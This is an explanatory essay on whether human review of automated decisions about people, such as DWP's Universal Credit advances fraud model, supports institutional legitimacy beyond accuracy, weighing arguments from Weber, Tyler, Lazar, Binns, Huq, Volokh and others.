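# Human review of automated decisions as a source of institutional legitimacy

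## What human review is and what legitimacy means

Many organisations use software to make or recommend decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit or release a prisoner. Many of them also use human review, in which a person examines the software's output and can change it. The usual reason for human review is that people catch errors and keep the system running. Advocates also argue, less often and less precisely, that it keeps an institution legitimate in the eyes of the people it decides about.

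The British benefits system offers an ordinary example of human review. Universal Credit is the main working-age benefit, and claimants can ask for an advance if they cannot cover their bills before the first payment arrives. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the department uses a machine-learning model to assess the fraud risk of these requests before paying them. The model was trained on past fraudulent claims. Counsel's *Good decision making* says that the model gives each claimant a risk score and that requests above a threshold go to DWP staff. Big Issue reports the department's assurance that a human will still make the final decision on payments.

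Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that over three years DWP staff rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had marked as high-risk. This saved less than £5 million, or about £700 per rejection at most. In its fairness assessment of the model, DWP counts 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25 alone. If the other years were similar, staff rejected roughly one flagged request for every 600 advances that DWP paid.

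In each of those 7,000 refusals, software scored the request, and an official looked at it and turned it down. The official's purpose depended partly on their place in the process.

### Forms of human review

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, define an automated decision system as any combination of people and technology that uses computation to automate, wholly or in part, the making of decisions about people. The DWP model qualifies even though an official makes the final decision, because the model automates part of the decision by selecting whose request gets a closer look. A decision subject is the person such a system makes a decision about.

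The phrase "human in the loop" is much looser. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) applies it to anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) complains that people increasingly use it to suggest safety while paying too little attention to what the oversight consists of. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a more precise test. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can step in to prevent, change or override one.

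A human is in the loop when a computer acts only after somebody approves, and on the loop when it acts unless somebody vetoes within a set time. The two can look similar from the outside, since the same person may sit at the same screen reading the same file. A mandatory sign-off counts as in the loop however routine it has become, because the distinction depends on the person's place in the process, not on how carefully they read. Whether reviewers slide into following the machine, a tendency known as automation bias, is an empirical question.

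The label also applies to a particular decision process, not to a whole system. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route. Similarly, an official decides whether to refuse requests that the advances model scores high, but the model does not send the official low-scoring requests, so "human in the loop" may fit the flagged requests and not the rest.

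In review on appeal, a person re-examines a decision that has already taken effect, usually because the decision subject has asked. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls this a "credible second look" and thinks it needs accessible ways to challenge a decision, an impartial reviewer and redress that works. These conditions are close to the meaning of contestability, which is a decision subject's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. Claimants who cannot find or use their right of appeal have very little of this ability.

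The forms of review differ in what happens when the reviewer is absent. With a human in the loop, the claim waits. With a human on the loop, the decision goes out anyway. On appeal, the original decision stands until someone reviews it.

Some kinds of oversight may matter a good deal but are not human review, because they don't give the refused claimant a person who can change the refusal. Baum and Laux's human on the loop can also be someone who audits the logs every week and adjusts the system, but those adjustments affect only later cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes another category, the human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance and so sees harm to individuals late.

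### Operational stability and other reasons for a reviewer

Crootof and colleagues list nine things that policymakers might want a human in the loop to do. The most familiar is correction, which covers plain mistakes, bias, and cases where a sound general rule gives the wrong result in particular circumstances. They give the example of a model that estimates the risk of a medical treatment by assuming blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Another is resilience, where a person takes over or shuts the system down when it fails, as a pilot does when the autopilot puts a plane into a dive.

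Correction and resilience both serve operational stability, meaning that the system works as intended, with few errors, stoppages or losses. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency shows the harm that errors can do. Its software, MIDAS, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found a 93 percent error rate in the fully automated fraud findings and 44 percent where a human had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap, and 44 percent is still a terrible error rate. After a class-action lawsuit, the state promised to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

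The other seven roles have less to do with performance. A reviewer may give reasons that make a decision easier to accept (Crootof and colleagues call this the justificatory role), show respect for the person affected (the dignitary role), or be available to take the blame. A reviewer may also stand in for human values or serve as proof that the organisation has acted, slow the process down, preserve a job, or help users deal with the system. One person often fills several of these roles at once, and a regulator might want some of them filled even if that makes decisions less accurate.

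This overlap makes the second reason for human review hard to test. In Michigan, findings with human involvement had far fewer errors. If claimants had accepted those findings more readily, that alone would not have shown whether they were responding to the presence of a person or to the better decisions.

### Legitimacy as belief

The sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a fact about what people believe. He held that every system of authority rests on a belief that gives prestige to those who exercise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) lists his three sources for that belief as tradition, the charisma of a ruler, and trust in legality. A benefits office depends on trust in legality. In Weber's terms, a claimant who accepts a refusal from an official she has never met does so because she believes the official is applying valid rules. Weber also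 held that an order people believe in is more stable than one that rests on self-interest or habit. Stability in this sense means that people continue to go along with an institution, which is separate from whether its software works.

The political theorist David Beetham thought Weber's account of legitimacy was incomplete. For Beetham, power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is not quite the same as people believing it is legitimate. A claimant may never have considered whether software should score her, yet still hold views about privacy or suspicion that would rule it out. A survey limited to whether she accepts the decision would not reveal those views.

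Weber wrote about political orders, but the standard definition for organisations in general comes from the sociologist Mark Suchman. In 1995 he described legitimacy as a generalised perception or assumption that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within a socially constructed system of norms, values, beliefs and definitions. Suchman later recommended dropping "desirable" because it invited confusion with status and reputation, and an organisation can be legitimate without anybody admiring it. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, including Suchman, 2016) shortened the definition to the perceived appropriateness of an organisation to a social system, in terms of its rules, values, norms and definitions. It also distinguishes organisations that people take for granted from those that people have examined and found proper, and treats the first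 group as more secure.

Deephouse and colleagues also use an older distinction between performance challenges and value challenges to an organisation's legitimacy. In a performance challenge, critics claim that the organisation has failed to deliver what it exists to deliver. In a value challenge, they dispute the mission itself, however well the organisation carries it out. For the advances model, "it flags the wrong people" is a performance challenge, and "the state should not score poor people for suspicion" is a value challenge. Both count as challenges to legitimacy, so Suchman's definition does not by itself separate legitimacy from performance.

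The psychologist Tom Tyler asked what makes people accept an authority's decisions, including decisions that go against them. His answer was procedural justice, the fairness of the way an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from the outcome. *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) drew on interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had recently called the police, been stopped by them or gone to court. Tyler compared how well the favourability and the perceived fairness of the outcome and treatment predicted residents' satisfaction and their views of the authorities. Adding fairness to favourability explained about 24 percentage points more of the variation in these attitudes, while adding favourability to fairness explained about one point more.

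Those fairness judgements covered outcomes as well as procedures, and each respondent gave all the answers in one interview, so the study cannot show that fair procedure caused the acceptance. Later work also used experiments, and MacCoun's review of three decades of research, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, found that people care about process even when they lose, a result that held across methods and across North America, Europe and Asia. Outcomes also matter. Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, cite research on American courts in which people who disagreed with a ruling tended to think the court less legitimate.

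Tyler found seven things that shaped whether people thought an authority had acted fairly: its effort to be fair, its honesty, its ethical conduct, the chance to present their case, the quality of the decision, the chance to have errors corrected, and the absence of bias. A human reviewer might supply several of these, and error correction is close to what review on appeal offers. Tyler measured error correction by asking whether respondents knew of any agency they could have complained to, and only a third did.

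### Entitlement, trust and three places to look for legitimacy

Weber, Suchman and Tyler all describe perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that an institution is entitled to decide and does so properly. Normative legitimacy is the institution's actual entitlement, whatever people believe. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) describes the first as the question of why people put up with others' power over them, and the second as the question of whether they should.

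Stone and Mittelstadt warn that perceived legitimacy can differ from actual legitimacy, and name Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron as companies that enjoyed good standing until their misconduct came out. They expect the gap to be wider for automated systems because people stop questioning a system they deal with every day, software looks objective, and firms often keep its workings secret. Human review can also widen the gap. If an official signs every refusal without reading it, claimants who know only that an official signed may think better of the department, even though it is no more entitled to refuse them. *Strange Loops*, by Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, is about whether it matters that humans merely appear to be involved in a decision.

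Trust, unlike legitimacy, is a willingness to rely on an institution without checking it. Waldman and Martin, following earlier work in political science, treat legitimacy, fairness and trust as separate concepts, and tie trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. A claimant who keeps copies of every letter because the benefits office loses things does not trust it much, but she may fully accept that it is entitled to decide her claim. She may also trust her sister completely with money, although her sister has no authority to award benefits. Researchers sometimes survey people about trust and report the answers as legitimacy, or the reverse, so the wording of the question matters.

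Political scientists further divide legitimacy by the part of the process that people are judging. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on who has a say, from output legitimacy, which depends on what the decision achieves. Vivien Schmidt and others added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is open, accountable and fair. In the advances model, input legitimacy depends on whether claimants or their representatives had any influence over whether requests are scored and on what basis. Throughput legitimacy depends on how the scoring and the official's review work, and output legitimacy on whether fraud falls and honest claimants get their money in time.

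Researchers can measure input, throughput and output legitimacy in a survey. In one approach that Waldman and Martin describe, respondents say whether people like them took part (input), whether the process was appropriate, fair and satisfactory (throughput), and whether the decision would attain its goals (output). Human review belongs mainly to throughput. Output legitimacy, measured this way, is close to a public rating of operational performance, so a result about "legitimacy" based only on output scores is weak evidence on whether legitimacy is a goal separate from performance.

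### The claim in three parts

Practitioners often make the case for human review in broad terms. TDWI's *Role of Human in the Loop in AI Data Management* (2025), an article for data professionals, warns that too little human oversight can lead to unchecked bias, regulatory breaches or a loss of public trust. Wong, in a conference paper on the governance of AI in business, links governance to stakeholder trust and organisational legitimacy and calls AI adoption both a strategic and a technical matter. The strongest version of the claim is that human review preserves public trust, an organisation's values and its strategic intent, beyond any effect it has on operational stability, and each part of that claim needs different evidence.

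The most direct evidence about public trust is an experiment that tells some people that a human reviewed a decision and tells others that nobody did, with the outcome and error rate held constant. If trust or perceived legitimacy is higher in the first group, the reviewer's presence contributes to it. Such an experiment tests only apparent review, because participants react to a description. Evidence from outside the laboratory would help show whether people complain less, appeal less or keep using a service when real reviewers are at work, and how trust changes when people learn that the reviewers did very little.

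Organisational values are the standards that an organisation says it follows, such as treating vulnerable customers with care. Evidence about them comes from what reviewers do when the software's recommendation conflicts with such a standard. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is a starting point, but a low rate could mean either good software or inattentive reviewers. The figure of 7,000 rejected advances is not enough to calculate this rate, because it leaves out the flagged requests that officials approved. Better evidence would be a record of how often reviewers noticed when a recommendation was accurate by the software's own measure but wrong by the organisation's stated standard.

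Strategic intent is the long-term purpose that an organisation's leaders want its individual decisions to serve. It is the hardest part to test because each decision can look reasonable while thousands of them together work against that purpose, and a reviewer who sees one file at a time may not notice. Useful evidence would cover years and show whether reviewers' objections reached the people who set policy, whether those people then changed or withdrew the system, and whether similar organisations without reviewers moved further from their leaders' intent. A company's statement that it keeps humans involved for the sake of its mission does not show that their involvement serves that mission.

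## Arguments that legitimacy is a goal separate from performance

Anyone who claims that human review protects trust, values or strategic intent has to explain why better decisions would not protect them equally well. If a reviewer makes people trust a benefits office only by catching its mistakes, legitimacy is a by-product of operational stability, and nobody needs to pursue it separately. One way to test whether review contributes anything else is to imagine a case where it makes decisions worse.

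In a hypothetical case, software makes 10,000 decisions on benefit claims and gets 500 of them wrong. The agency then has people review every decision. The reviewers correct 100 of the wrong decisions but reverse 150 correct ones, which leaves 550 wrong. They override 2.5 percent of all decisions, and three in five of those overrides are mistakes. If errors were all that mattered, the agency should end the reviews.

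Whether it would lose anything else by doing so depends on the reviewers' purpose. Of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list, correction has plainly failed here. Resilience might survive, since a reviewer who is poor at spotting single errors could still notice that the software has started refusing everybody. A rise in errors also does not automatically prevent reviewers from giving reasons, showing respect or taking responsibility. The remaining roles do less for the claimant. Preserving an official's job does not entitle the agency to refuse her, and neither does slowing the process down or helping users with the system. A reviewer who serves only as proof that the agency has acted may raise perceived legitimacy without adding normative legitimacy. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently play this role.

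They also distinguish two versions of the claim about dignity. In the strong version, human involvement in itself makes a decision more humane. In the weak version, the reviewer shows respect by doing something useful, such as considering the claimant's circumstances or giving her a chance to object. If the strong version is right, all 10,000 claimants gained something, including the 150 whose correct decisions the reviewers replaced with wrong ones. That is hard to believe, since those 150 would take little comfort in knowing that a human had made the mistake. A good argument for legitimacy as a separate goal has to identify something besides a correct answer that a reviewer, or some other arrangement, could give claimants.

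### Authorisation

Abiri argues that an AI system could be aligned, meaning that it pursues the right objectives and behaves safely, and still lack legitimacy. The argument concerns perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief in an institution's right to decide. Its main premise is that this belief depends on good results and also on whether whoever made the rules was entitled to make them, whether people can follow the reasons, and whether they can challenge a decision. A system could produce excellent results without meeting any of these other conditions. Abiri concludes that regulators should treat legitimacy as an aim in its own right, alongside alignment.

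Abiri calls social media a "working proof of concept" and infers from it that people can find a system useful without accepting its owner's right to run it. By the usual measures of media performance, the platforms were a large improvement, because they gave far more people the means to publish, organise and reach an audience. They still faced a crisis of trust. People asked why a handful of companies should set the rules for public speech, and the companies risked losing their audience and being regulated more tightly.

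The social media example is limited because the platforms' critics complained about results too. Anger about harassment or false stories is anger about performance, judged by a broader measure than reach and ease of posting. The example therefore shows that a platform can be useful without being accepted, but it doesn't show that a platform without those failings would have met the same resistance. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, is a better case for Abiri. Abiri accepts that procedures of this kind can make moderation less arbitrary, but thinks they cannot explain why a company or its chief executive should hold so much power over public speech. If people keep making that complaint after moderation improves, they were objecting to more than the quality of the moderation.

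In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) rules out bad results by imagining an AI that carries out any specified task perfectly, without factual errors or bias. Someone must still decide which purposes the system should serve and whose interests count, and someone must answer for the result. Yao assumes that the system has no authority over these questions, so the thought experiment cannot prove that it lacks this authority. It does show that telling a claimant "the software never makes mistakes" does not answer her question about who decided that her savings should disqualify her.

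Abiri proposes three principles for regulators:

- Integration means making the rules in places that a community already accepts as entitled to make them. For public agencies these are statutes and formal rulemaking. For private companies they might be industry codes that a regulator supervises.
- Familiarity means publishing rules and reasons in forms that people already know how to use, such as a plain-language rulebook with stable terms, a log of changes, and a short statement of reasons when an update alters an important trade-off.
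- Contestation is the credible second look. Abiri wants short, published deadlines, reviewers with a guaranteed right to see the material they need, and a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rules that changed as a result. An agency's silence should not count as a refusal.

Of the three principles, only contestation involves anyone looking at an individual decision, and only for people who ask. The reviewers in the example added nothing to the agency's authorisation, because they did not write the eligibility rules or make it easier for claimants to find out who did. An agency could satisfy all three principles without reviewers at the first stage, and 10,000 human sign-offs would not guarantee that it met any of them.

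Abiri also warns that people will learn an appeals process is for show if it never changes anything. They may take a while to notice. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which the outward forms of law, without rights guarantees or independent courts, raised perceived legitimacy among Chinese respondents, even for online censorship. This supports the claim that perceived legitimacy can change independently of a policy's merits, and is also a reason not to pursue perceived legitimacy for its own sake.

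### Reasons

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, is less concerned with what people believe about those who govern them than with what the governors owe them. The argument has four premises:

1. Power over other people is always suspect, because it exposes them to wrongful interference, places them below whoever holds it, and takes shared decisions out of their hands.
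2. Using power for good ends does not remove the suspicion. Those who govern must also use it in the right way and have the right to use it.
3. They meet these conditions only if members of the community can find out whether they do. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.
4. Members of the community can find out only if those who govern can explain how they reach their decisions.

It follows that anyone who governs through software owes the community an explanation, however good the software's decisions are.

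Lazar illustrates the publicity requirement with a town that wants 100 litter constables. A computer picks residents at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The town did choose her, but she cannot prove it, so Lazar thinks the attempt to give her authority has failed. Even if her order is sensible, the passer-by has no reason to treat it as more than a stranger's opinion.

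In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese (2023) argues that agencies can meet a duty to give reasons quite easily, because American administrative law has never required exhaustive explanations. An official who penalises a food company for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could describe the type of algorithm it uses, state the algorithm's objective, and show that the results meet that objective at least as well as the existing process does. If this is enough, an adequate explanation is mostly proof that the system performs well, and legitimacy is barely a separate goal.

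Lazar points out that many predictions about people cannot be checked the way a thermometer can be checked against a better one. If a judge detains a defendant because a model predicts that he will be rearrested, nobody will learn what he would have done if released. The designers of such systems also make value judgements, such as how many honest claimants to delay for each fraud they catch, and testing whether the system meets its objective does not test those judgements. Lazar accepts that a sensible patient would choose an unexplained treatment over a well-understood one that works less well. But medicine has randomised trials, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors and to think their doctors share their goals. A claimant facing a fraud model may have none of these assurances. Lazar's reply is convincing for predictions that nobody can verify and for contested objectives.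 It is weaker for a routine calculation with a known right answer, where Coglianese's comparison with the thermometer seems fair.

Some critics want more than an explanation of the system. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines an AI that accurately predicts how a good human judge would decide a case. The AI would still base its prediction on correlations between features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. If a verdict reached that way is defective, greater accuracy cannot fix it, because the system is already accurate.

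Lazar concludes that those who govern owe the duty mainly to the political community, and can meet it by being able to explain the system on demand to a reasonably competent citizen. This does not require a person at every decision, or even an explanation of each one. The agency's gain in the example therefore depends on what the reviewers wrote down. If they recorded why they changed those 250 decisions, citizens have a little more material for judging how the agency uses its power. If they gave no reasons, citizens gain no such material, and the agency still makes 50 more errors. Even written reasons can mislead. Crootof and colleagues note that a reviewer who does not understand the basis for the software's recommendation can offer little more than a rationalisation after the fact.

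### Individual justice

An agency could explain its system fully to the public, and a claimant could still complain that it had treated her as a type rather than an individual. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) examines "individual justice", the idea that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. This idea often lies behind calls for human judgement.

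Binns argues that people have a claim to individual justice, at least when a decision matters to them, and that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. A predictive model generalises from earlier cases, and a fixed rule applies categories that somebody chose in advance. Neither can respond to a fact that matters in this case but that nobody thought to include, whereas a person can.

Writing about courts, Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that a predictive algorithm draws its authority from knowledge of a population, whereas the law has traditionally claimed credibility from careful evaluation of the individual. In experiments by Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), reported in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ordinary participants raised related concerns, including generalisation, arbitrariness and indignity.

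One objection is that people also generalise, often badly. An experienced official's sense of a case comes largely from earlier cases. Officials also respond to irrelevant factors. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. They add that if reviewers tailor every decision, similar cases are no longer treated alike, and the reviewers may introduce errors that an accurate system would have avoided. Something similar happened to the 150.

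A defender of Binns can answer that the claim is about what human judgement makes possible, so careless reviewers do not refute it. For example, a claimant might have missed three appointments because she was looking after her dying father, and the form might have no box for this. A person can listen to her explanation and see that it changes the case, even if many people in that job would not bother. This is a fair answer, but it only justifies departing from the general rule for a specific reason. It does not justify letting reviewers reconsider every file according to their own sense of fairness.

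Individual justice may also not be fully separate from performance. Crootof and colleagues count tailoring to circumstances as part of correction. In the example, if "wrong" means "contrary to the agency's general rule", a reviewer may have been right to depart from the rule in some of the 150 spoiled decisions. Suppose that this is true of 30 of them. Judged on their own facts, those 30 decisions were wrong before the review and right after it. That makes 530 wrong decisions before the review and 520 after it, so the reviewers improved performance after all. For those 30 people, Binns's argument is a reason to measure accuracy differently. The claim that a person is entitled to have somebody consider her own case, even when the answer will be the same, remains separate from performance. On that view, all 10,000 claimants gained something, provided that the reviewers actually read the files.

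Taken strictly, this would require a person to be involved in every decision, because the agency can't tell in advance which file contains the unusual fact. The claimant often knows, however, and an appeal is enough if she has a chance to explain why she missed the appointments. An appeal works less well for someone who doesn't know which facts about her life the agency would consider relevant.

### Role-reversibility

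In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, those who pass judgement should themselves be vulnerable to the same process and its effects. Someone in that position judges with the thought "there but for the grace of God go I", which makes judgement a form of self-rule instead of something that outsiders impose. Because an AI judge can never be a defendant, they argue that certain judgements should stay with people, even if machines become better at them by every practical measure.

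Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury, whose members are citizens who could one day be on trial themselves. They argue that this explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping juries, though they do not claim that juries came about because of it. They also say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

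Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve in some other way. One possible end is to restrain human judges, who might become careless or cruel if they could never face their own sentences. Software has no comfortable life that might make it indifferent to the defendant. If role-reversibility matters only because it restrains human judges, it could be essential for them without serving any purpose for machines. This objection is powerful because it explains the ideal's appeal without extending the ideal to AI.

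The best answer is to name an end that software cannot achieve. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) propose mercy. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. A programmer could write a rule that reduces penalties for first offenders, but a defendant who gets that reduction receives what the rule entitles him to, which is arguably not the same as being shown mercy. The real disagreement is over whether he has any reason to care about the difference if he serves the same sentence either way. The answer works only if the value of mercy depends partly on who grants it and why.

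A count of errors includes merciful decisions alongside those made because a reviewer misread the file. In some of the 150 spoiled decisions, the rule may have required a refusal, but the reviewer approved the claim because she thought she might be in the same trouble one day. Mercy cannot excuse all 150, however, since some reviewers refused valid claims. It is also unclear how far an argument built on criminal trials extends to thousands of routine benefit decisions, especially if the officials who make them never expect to claim benefits themselves.

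A jury decides the case itself, so a person who only signs off on the software's recommendations would be a poor substitute, even if they did so for all 10,000 claims. An appeal comes closer if the reviewer can decide the case afresh. It is also a fairly good place to consider mercy, because people generally ask for mercy after a rule has gone against them.

### Answerability

When an institution wrongs somebody through a bad decision, a person must also be able to admit the fault, accept the blame and repair the damage. Software cannot do this, and deleting a faulty model does not provide an apology or compensation. Lazar adds that complex systems make it easy to obscure who was responsible for a decision. An institution that automates its decisions must therefore keep somebody who answers for them, however accurate the software becomes.

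In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) call the decisions for which a human must remain answerable the "non-delegable core" of government. They treat accountability as part of governing, so better software cannot substitute for it. They say explicitly that their claim is about the accountability a decision requires, not the quality of the software's output.

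In practice, the person held responsible is often the wrong one. Crootof and colleagues borrow two terms for this. A "liability sponge" soaks up the blame for an incident, sometimes without having any real power over the outcome. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame in a way that protects the technology and the people behind it, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Their example is the collision of the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain*. The notice showing which station controlled the steering was so small that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong one. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then set aside almost $500 million to fit its destroyers with a revised version of the navigation system. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology faced any known consequences.

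In that case, having a human in the loop arguably made the institution less accountable. Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight often legitimises a government's use of faulty algorithms without addressing what is wrong with them.

The argument still holds if it sets stricter conditions for who can be held responsible. Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold a person responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Engin and colleagues likewise reject the assumption that having a human formally present is enough for accountability. But the person responsible is then likely to be a senior official rather than a reviewer with a queue of files, because a senior official is more likely to be able to withdraw a faulty model, reopen old cases and compensate people.

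By this standard, the agency in the example may have become worse. Its reviewers signed all 550 wrong decisions, including 400 software errors they failed to correct. If managers now blame the reviewers for those errors, claimants will find it harder to reach anyone who can change the system. The agency would do better to make one named official accountable for the software and to give appeal staff the power to reverse decisions and pay people back, neither of which involves having a person review every decision.

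### Moving the reviewers to appeals

Of these arguments, only the strong version of the dignity claim and the strict reading of individual justice support checking all 10,000 decisions. The choice of which decisions to review also affects performance, because the same reviewers can make results worse when they check every decision and better when they hear only appeals.

In the example, the reviewers corrected 20 percent of the wrong decisions and wrongly changed about 1.6 percent of the right ones. Because there were 19 right decisions for every wrong one, they added more errors than they removed. Suppose instead that they review only appeals, and that 400 claimants appeal, half of whom received a wrong decision. At the same rates, the reviewers would correct 40 decisions and wrongly change about three. Total errors would fall from 500 to about 463, even though the reviewers would read only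 4 percent of the files. At these rates, review reduces errors whenever more than about 7.3 percent of the cases that reach a reviewer are wrong. The conflict between legitimacy and performance in the original example therefore came largely from sending every case to the reviewers.

The result depends on who appeals. If claimants with correct decisions appealed as often as those with wrong ones, only 5 percent of the appeals would involve a mistake, and the reviewers would again do more harm than good. Claimants would rarely appeal mistakes in their own favour. Even with the more favourable numbers, 160 people with good grounds would appeal and lose, and another 300 with wrong decisions would never appeal.

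Coglianese, who is otherwise optimistic about automated government, thinks agencies will have to keep giving people the chance to deal with a human being, express their views and have their difficulties acknowledged. Even an official who can only listen, and so is not a reviewer, could help some of those 300 people realise they have grounds for an appeal.

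## Arguments against treating legitimacy as a separate goal

Some legal scholars think that an agency should make the best decisions it can, and that treating legitimacy as a separate goal adds cost but little benefit. Other critics accept that legitimacy differs from performance but doubt that human reviewers can provide it. Sending reviewers only the appeals removes much of the conflict between legitimacy and accuracy.

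### Better decisions as the only goal

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers whether people should have a legal right to have a human decide their case. Nearly every automated decision already involves humans, because people choose the model's training data and its target. The right therefore adds something only if a person exercises judgement after the software has classified the individual. Huq examines four possible justifications for this later step: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider social effects. Huq concludes that none of them supports a general right.

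Huq also doubts that facing a human is always better for people's dignity. A claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and perhaps dislikes her. Software is impersonal, which might spare welfare claimants some of the stigma. The wish to talk to a human could be little more than an "aesthetic preference", and the next generation may not share it.

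The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person checked the result and found the mistake. Huq answers that policymakers should consider all the decisions a system produces, including the new mistakes that reviewers introduce. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges to depart from the sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. Huq borrows the term "undue process" for a safeguard that does more harm than good. However, the sentencing example is better evidence about consistency than about error, because wider differences between judges do not show which sentences were wrong.

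Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed data and must meet common industry standards. Huq wants further work on how it should satisfy due process, privacy and equality. Huq would still not use software for questions of cause and value, or for decisions with too little past data to learn from.

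In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) applies similar reasoning to courts, arguing that a program should qualify as a judge if its opinions are good enough, however it arrives at them. Volokh would give the same cases to the program and to, say, ten average human judges, then ask a panel of experts which of the anonymous opinions persuade them. The program passes if it does as well as the average human. Panellists who care about compassion can look for compassionate judgments, so Volokh sees no need for the program to feel compassion. In a lecture quoted in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), Volokh said it "becomes hard to say why we should prefer" judges whose work is provably worse.

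Coglianese also cites a 2011 study of the kind of officials whom software would replace. Among the fifteen most active judges in one Social Security office, the share of disability claims granted ranged from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. Unless some judges received far weaker claims than others, a claimant's chances depended heavily on which judge heard the claim. Coglianese also thinks that automation can make agencies more accountable to legislatures. Thousands of officials can each drift from a statute's purpose, whereas software must be given a goal in precise mathematical terms, which could push lawmakers to state their goals more clearly.

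Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that bad human decisions do not by themselves justify machine ones, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a fair warning, but to the extent that it depends on what software cannot do, it weakens as software improves.

A stronger reply starts from what Huq and Volokh concede. Huq admits in a footnote that he offers no full theory of what makes a state legitimate, and so has no complete answer to someone who thinks legitimacy requires personal participation. Volokh thinks American courts could not simply adopt a program that had passed the test, because the Constitution contemplates human judges, and he wants supermajority support for so dramatic a change. He even accepts that the public's refusal to see AI judging as legitimate, rational or not, may be reason enough to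 reject it. So even in an argument designed to judge opinions purely by their quality, a program could win every contest and still lack the authority to sentence anyone.

Coglianese makes a different kind of exception, proposing a "right to human empathy" instead of a right to a human decision, because the Supreme Court's usual test for due process leaves out listening and concern. That test, from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, weighs the private interests at stake, the errors that more procedure would prevent, and the cost to the government. Accurate, cheap software should do well on it.

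Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, likewise concludes that the right has "failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity, but wants the law to find other ways to foster human agency. One candidate is an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, which Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for in *The Right to Contest AI*. Such a right would not require a person to approve every decision, but it would have helped Catherine Taylor, because even a well-calibrated system can work from a record that is wrong about her.

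### Belief and authority

Human review may raise trust in an agency, but that does not show that the agency deserves it. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that research on automated decisions often confuses legitimacy with public acceptance, and at other times with accuracy, fairness, expertise or efficiency. They ask why some people may hold power over others in a society of free and equal people. They define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests, which covers the designers and vendors of a system as well as the official who uses it.

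Stone and Mittelstadt reject public acceptance as a test of legitimacy because the public can be mistaken. Mistakes are especially likely with software, and out of habit people tend not to question a platform they depend on or the software it uses. People who argue about legitimacy are also arguing about what an institution is entitled to do, whether or not the public accepts it. If someone calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate, a favourable opinion poll would not refute them. Stone and Mittelstadt still think perceived legitimacy is worth studying because institutions need public support to keep operating, and campaigners can use that need to force changes, as they did over sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple.

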